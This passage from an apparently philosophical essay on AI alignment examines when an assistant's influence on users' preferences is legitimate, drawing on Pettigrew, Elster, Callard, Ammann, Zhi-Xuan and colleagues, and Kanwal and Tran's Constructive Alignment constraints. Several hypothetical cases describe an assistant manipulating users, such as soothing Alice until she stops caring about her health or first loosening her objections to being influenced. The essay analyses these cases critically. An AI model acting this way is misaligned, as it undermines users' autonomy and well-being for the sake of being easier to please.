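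That second result is uncomfortable, because Pettigrew introduced the happy parent as a case where nudging seemed illegitimate. The result depends on how strong an attachment adoption creates. If the new parent valued his life at 20 instead of 128, adoption would score 11 and the nudge would fail. At 128, his present self would need about 97% of the weight to block the nudge. An influence that makes people care intensely about its results can therefore pass this test despite their earlier objections. Pettigrew might answer that a life someone values so highly really is better for him, but a developer who accepted this would have little reason to object to Alice's soothing assistant.

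Whoever applies the test also has to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests working them out from what people say and how they have chosen before. If a woman says she doesn't recognize herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that parent little weight. But he accepts that people often haven't set any weights. Many have never considered how much their retired selves should count, so the government has no weight to discover.

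### Full knowledge and consent in advance

Nadia's problem, like the one Carroll and colleagues describe, would remain even with full knowledge, although no AI has changed her. An assistant that knew all her present and future values would still need a way to set $w$.

The assistant could ask Nadia for her weights, but present Nadia would be answering, and later Nadia might weigh things differently. Pettigrew doesn't think this is a problem for a person who is choosing for herself. He compares her present self to a head of department, who must treat her colleagues fairly but needn't ask how they would divide the weight if they had her job. This defence is harder to apply to an assistant, because it isn't one of Nadia's selves and never takes a turn as head.

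Asking for consent in advance has a different weakness. If the change is epistemically transformative, Paul's argument implies that nobody can be fully informed when they agree to it. An assistant could tell the deaf man how many people with implants are glad they got them, but not what hearing would be like for him. His consent would be better informed afterwards, but by then the implant might have changed the preferences he uses to judge it.

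Consent in advance still has some value. People can knowingly accept a risk they don't fully understand, and they can learn more about it from the testimony of similar people. Most of an assistant's influence also concerns things people already know well. Alice knows what burgers, salads and worry are like, so she could understand an offer to soothe her and turn it down. Respecting her refusal would protect her from the assistant, but it would also give present Alice the final say over her later selves.

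Consulting more people beforehand helps less if none of them has had the experience, as with a change that nobody has yet been through. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that transformative experiences limit people's ability to make informed plans, both together and alone.

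## Which kinds of influence are legitimate

To weigh a person's selves against each other, someone has to choose the weights, and a later self may reject them. Another approach is to judge how preferences changed, without deciding which ones are better. A teacher may lead a pupil to love Bach, and an advertisement may lead a viewer to want a car. Many people would trust the first change more than the second, even if they didn't rank music above cars.

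### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fox to question whether satisfying people's wants is the right test of a just society. If only satisfied wants matter, a farmer who fences off the grapes does the fox no harm, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it was convinced it couldn't have them, so its not wanting them can hardly justify the fence. Elster calls wants like the fox's, which adjust to what is possible, adaptive preferences.

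The fox in the fable also wrongly believes that the ripe grapes are sour. The problem would remain if he made no mistake and simply lost his taste for grapes without knowing why. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have may end up just as content, but his case is different because he chose to change what he wants.

Philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences are bad for the people who hold them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the worry that people adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions. For example, a girl might stop wanting an education because no school near her admits girls. A government that went by her current preferences would leave her without an education, and she would be content with that.

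Defenders of adaptive preferences reply that adapting is often sensible. A man who is too short for professional basketball may take up coaching and come to love it. These defenders would accept an adaptive preference if the person endorses it on reflection, but it is hard to say how much reflection to require. People can endorse almost anything after a little thought, and requiring full information brings back the problems of idealized preferences. Another view is that adaptive preferences are bad when they result from an influence that the person can't be aware of. By this test, the fox's preference is bad and the coach's is acceptable, but so is the preference of a girl who knows exactly why she gave up on school.

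The girl may be right to make the best of her situation, but the schools would still be wrong to exclude her, because her contentment can't justify the exclusion that caused it. Similarly, if an assistant stopped showing Alice healthy restaurants, its developer couldn't defend this by pointing out that she no longer asks for them.

### Working toward a value

People also set out to acquire values, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, a student who doesn't much enjoy classical music may take a course on it because she has glimpsed something in it that she would like to appreciate. Callard's *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress* distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it. Most people believe that opera is valuable, but someone who values it also tends to act and feel in characteristic ways.

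The student doesn't yet care about the music for its own sake, so her reason for taking the course is hard to state. Callard says she has a proleptic reason, which combines something that appeals to her now, such as a friend's company at concerts, with the outlook of the listener she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has, so no rational extrapolation from present desires will produce this reason. If so, an AI that extrapolated the student's desires could miss what she is working toward. Yudkowsky might answer that the student already wishes to be someone who loves music, and that his proposal takes such wishes into account.

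According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, earlier work on big decisions assumed that a person decides once to be changed and the change then happens by itself. An aspirant keeps working at the change. A student learning to appreciate music, for example, can notice at any concert that she is bored and give up, while someone who accepts a vampire's bite decides only once.

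Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that the phenomenon is real but calls Callard's account of it "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. A student who already likes two or three pieces would have an ordinary reason to take the course. On either account, the student does much of the work of changing herself, which makes the change seem legitimate. But aspiration is neither sufficient nor necessary for legitimacy. A recruit may work hard to acquire a cult's values, and a father may come to love a child he never planned to have.

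### A teacher, a therapist and an advertiser

Suppose a teacher plays Bach to her six-year-old pupils every morning without telling them she hopes they will come to love it. To treat a man who avoids dogs, a therapist has him spend time closer and closer to one until he enjoys the company of dogs. An advertiser shows a car beside happy families until viewers want the car. The table compares these three cases by five possible standards of legitimate influence.

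| Standard | Teacher | Therapist | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is open about the aim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engages with the person's reasons | No | Mostly no | No |
| Has the person's consent | No | Yes | No |
| Leaves the change reversible | Not easily | Yes | Yes, if the wish fades without the advertisements |
| Has the person's endorsement before and after | Only after | Yes | Only after, from satisfied buyers |

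The teacher doesn't fully meet any of the standards and the advertiser meets two, yet most people would find the teacher's influence more acceptable. Each standard therefore wrongly counts against at least one good influence. For example, the pupils are too young to give meaningful consent, and the man loses his fear through practice rather than argument.

Each standard can also permit a bad influence. A casino could explain exactly how its machines keep people playing and still exploit them. Engagement with reasons, the standard closest to Askell and Carlsmith's rule on manipulation, would allow a salesman with a hundred true and relevant arguments for buying a car to use only the three most likely to persuade a particular customer. Consent fails when someone freely agrees to attend a cult's first meeting without knowing where it leads, because by the tenth meeting the cult may have produced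 her consent. Reversibility protects only people who want to reverse the change. Bob can stop reading conspiracy theories whenever he likes, but once he believes them he doesn't want to.

Requiring people to endorse a change both beforehand and afterwards seems the most demanding standard, but an influence can produce both endorsements. Suppose a company spends a year running advertisements that make people ashamed of their bodies, then sells them a diet. Customers want the diet before they buy it and are glad of it afterwards. Asking them before the first advertisement would reveal the problem, but this check isn't always possible, since a six-year-old, for example, has no settled view of Bach to ask about.

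The five standards are more useful as evidence than as a definition, because requiring all of them would rule out the teacher and accepting any one as sufficient would let in the advertiser. Some evidence also lies outside the encounter. Parents and inspectors can watch what the teacher does, and she earns nothing extra when a pupil falls in love with Bach, whereas the advertiser is paid to make people want the car. In this respect, a chatbot whose developer profits from engagement resembles the advertiser.

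### Ammann on legitimate value change

Nora Ammann brought this question into AI alignment. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect these changes. Alignment must therefore ensure that AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out reward lock-in, which a simple ban on influence might allow.

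Ammann judges the legitimacy of a preference change by how far the person determines it and can slow, stop or redirect it. In one example, three people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley is repeatedly shown videos about jazz by a recommendation algorithm. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's a mixture, since Finley never set out to like jazz but was under far less pressure than Elsa.

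This standard explains those three cases well, but it is harder to apply to the teacher's pupils, who neither started the change nor know it is happening. Ammann presents it as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. The standard can also forbid changes that would have good results. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow have a say in the process, but thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

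### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the standard on social roles. They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its job, and a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that existing training already does this to some extent, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves.

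They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, and puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict. It also respects other people's values, and it lets the person's own values grow without manipulating or restricting them. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. An assistant following this advice would tell Taylor about life as a cook and as a teacher and leave the decision to Taylor, whereas the unanimity rule allowed it to push Taylor towards either career. It probably wouldn't soothe Alice until she stopped wishing to be healthy, even if that would leave her satisfied.

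Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate its norms, and that each norm have a justification none of them could reasonably reject. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably object and might receive a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour different norms for different systems over a single system that optimizes everyone's combined preferences. They think that no company or government has the incentives to build such a single system impartially, and that it would concentrate immense power.

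An assistant trained this way gains nothing by making Alice easier to please, because her satisfaction isn't the target. But the proposal would have the assistant let people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways without saying which ways those are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that society has to settle such norms collectively. Those are the right people to decide, but some of them may have adapted to bad conditions, as the girl without a school did, or may already have been influenced by AI.

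Negotiation also takes time and organization. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes research with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose preferred rules for AI differed from developers'. This difference is a good reason to consult these groups. But Li warns that consultation makes communities responsible for working out and communicating their values, so those with fewer resources to organize may end up with worse norms.

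### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to express limits on influence mathematically. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, developers govern the whole path that a person's preferences take, instead of satisfying the preferences the person has at one moment. The model extends the DR-MDP. At each step $t$, the world is in state $x_t$ and the person has preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs $b_t$. The AI takes an action $a_t$ within an interaction structure $m_t$, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for feedback. The next state follows

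$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).$$

Carroll and colleagues combined beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state. Separating the two allows one rule for false beliefs and another for changed preferences. Separating $a_t$ from $m_t$ helps show whether an influence came from what the AI learned or from a design that people chose.

The preferences $\theta_t$ have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice may crave a burger, plan to eat salad, think of herself as someone who looks after her health, and value security for her family. The system maximizes its estimate of her well-being over the whole path $\tau$,

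$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{R}^{\star}(\tau)\big],$$

but may use only policies $\pi$ that satisfy certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, because they limit how a system may change a person.

| Constraint | Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ | Conflict between layers of preference, given the person's situation and beliefs $s_t$ |
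| Reflective endorsement | $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ | Dissatisfaction with the path, judged by the person's final preferences |
| Bounded influence | $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$ | Distance from the preferences expected under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$ | Growth of factual error in any belief that shapes preferences |
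| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants |

The constants on the right of the first three conditions are tolerances that somebody has to set, and $\gamma$ can give later conflicts less weight.

Inner coherence addresses cases such as a man who neglects his family by working long hours to support them. A developer could measure conflict by comparing how two layers rank the same options. If Alice's craving ranks burger, pasta, salad and her identity ranks salad, pasta, burger, the layers disagree about all three pairs. After the assistant soothes her, both may rank burger first and agree on every pair, so the soothing makes the constraint easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran want practical choices to move into line with deeper commitments, but this measure doesn't record which layer changed.

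Reflective endorsement doesn't stop the soothing either. Like final evaluation, it uses the person's final preferences, and carefree Alice is satisfied with what happened. Kanwal and Tran note that a developer could instead require endorsement over a longer period. That would help only if the period included evenings when she was still health-minded.

The epistemic integrity constraint would protect Bob but let Diana's trainer nudge her. It can also permit beneficial influence. For example, Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. But the constraint covers only factual errors, so it would not protect Alice if the assistant made her care less about her health without misleading her.

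Bounded influence is therefore the main constraint left in her case. Let her concern for health be 1 when she is health-minded and 0 when she is carefree, and suppose it would stay at 1 without the assistant. If the assistant makes her carefree on the first evening and she stays that way, her concern differs from this baseline by 1 on each of ten evenings, for a total of 10. An influence budget $B$ of 2 would rule this out.

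The formula has some flaws. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the gap itself. If the assistant lowers Alice's concern at a constant 0.1 each evening, the gap reaches 0.2 on the second evening and exceeds a limit of 0.1. Comparing each evening's gap with the previous one would measure speed. The formula also compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to push a moderate voter to either political extreme, the average would stay the same and the measured influence would be zero. Finally, because the total keeps growing, a small but lasting change, such as a slight love of Bach, could eventually use up any budget.

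The choice of baseline affects the result too. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If the tutor would have taught children to love Bach, it is then acceptable for an AI to do the same. This makes sense if the tutor's influence is legitimate, but the formula can't establish that.

One measure of empowerment is how much a person's actions determine what happens next. If Alice has two buttons that reliably bring different meals, her choice can carry one bit of information about dinner, but it carries none if the assistant brings burgers whichever she presses. Kanwal and Tran would also count her ability to develop new beliefs and preferences, which is harder to measure than her control over dinner.

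### Who controls the constraints

An assistant might change a person's meta-preferences before changing the preferences they govern. Suppose Alice doesn't want anyone to alter how much she cares about her health. The assistant could first persuade her that people worry too much about being influenced, and then, with her permission, soothe her concern about her health. She would endorse the soothing before and after it happened.

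Constructive Alignment offers some protection against this. Its identity layer includes higher-order preferences about which motives should govern a person's behaviour, so bounded influence also limits changes to those preferences. The designers set the tolerances, so persuading Alice doesn't raise them. But this gives the designers more power, and Alice may be stuck with limits she rejects. If she set the limits herself, the assistant could try to change her mind about them.

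Designers have further discretion because well-being in the model includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. They also choose when to depart from a baseline of no intervention. Kanwal and Tran say this baseline is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, and that intervention may be necessary in such cases to preserve the person's agency. A designer could use the same argument to justify changing anyone whose preferences the designer dislikes.

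They reply that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, so designers influence preferences whether or not they mean to. They think it is better to state the value judgments openly, so others can examine them, than to leave them hidden in the design. They also acknowledge that their five constraints are only one possible set. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks designers could avoid such judgments, but it doesn't show that designers should be the ones to make them. The negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could help here, because stakeholders could agree on the baseline and the tolerances, and developers could then build systems that meet them.

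Measurement is a more immediate obstacle. Nobody can observe $\theta_t$ or $b_t$ directly, and asking people about their preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran describe how to measure conflict, endorsement and distance as open research questions. Where preferences are hidden, they suggest comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. They also propose that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool used briefly would need less scrutiny than a companion people talk to every day.

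### What developers could test now

Epistemic integrity is the easiest constraint to test on questions with known answers. A developer could ask people how likely they think various claims are to be true, let a random half use the assistant for a month, and then ask everyone again. The Brier score is one way to measure their error. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. If Alice gives a true health warning a probability of 0.9, her score is 0.01. If the assistant lowers her probability to 0.5, her score rises to 0.25 and the assistant has broken the constraint.

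Developers can also test bounded influence in randomized trials. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, personal conversations raised the share of people who would discuss personal issues with an AI by 12.8 percentage points compared with non-personal conversations. A developer who had set a limit of 5 points beforehand would have had to change the product. The trial can't establish whether 5 points is the right limit, and the developer would also need to look at individual changes, which can cancel out in the average.

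A pause in using an assistant can show whether people are able to correct course, as Ammann's standard requires. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 US election in which researchers had a random group of people deactivate Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Developers could pay random users to stop using an assistant for several weeks, then check whether their preferences move back and whether they choose to use it again. A pause wouldn't completely restore a person's earlier life, as the lasting changes to people's feeds on X showed.

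Users' reflective endorsement of a change in their preferences should be checked against a comparison group, because the AI's influence may have produced the endorsement. A developer could describe a typical change to similar people who have never used the assistant and ask whether they would accept it for themselves. If 90% of users approved but only 30% of non-users did, the users' approval alone would be weak evidence that the change was legitimate. The non-users could still be wrong, since the users might have learned something worthwhile.

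Inner coherence and empowerment are harder to test in full. To test coherence, a developer could compare the meals Alice plans a week ahead with those she orders when hungry. This would reveal some conflict between her goals and her cravings, but researchers have no agreed way to measure identity and values separately. To test empowerment, the developer could check whether the assistant still follows Alice's instructions when she changes them. This would test her control over the assistant, but not whether she remains free to start caring about something new.
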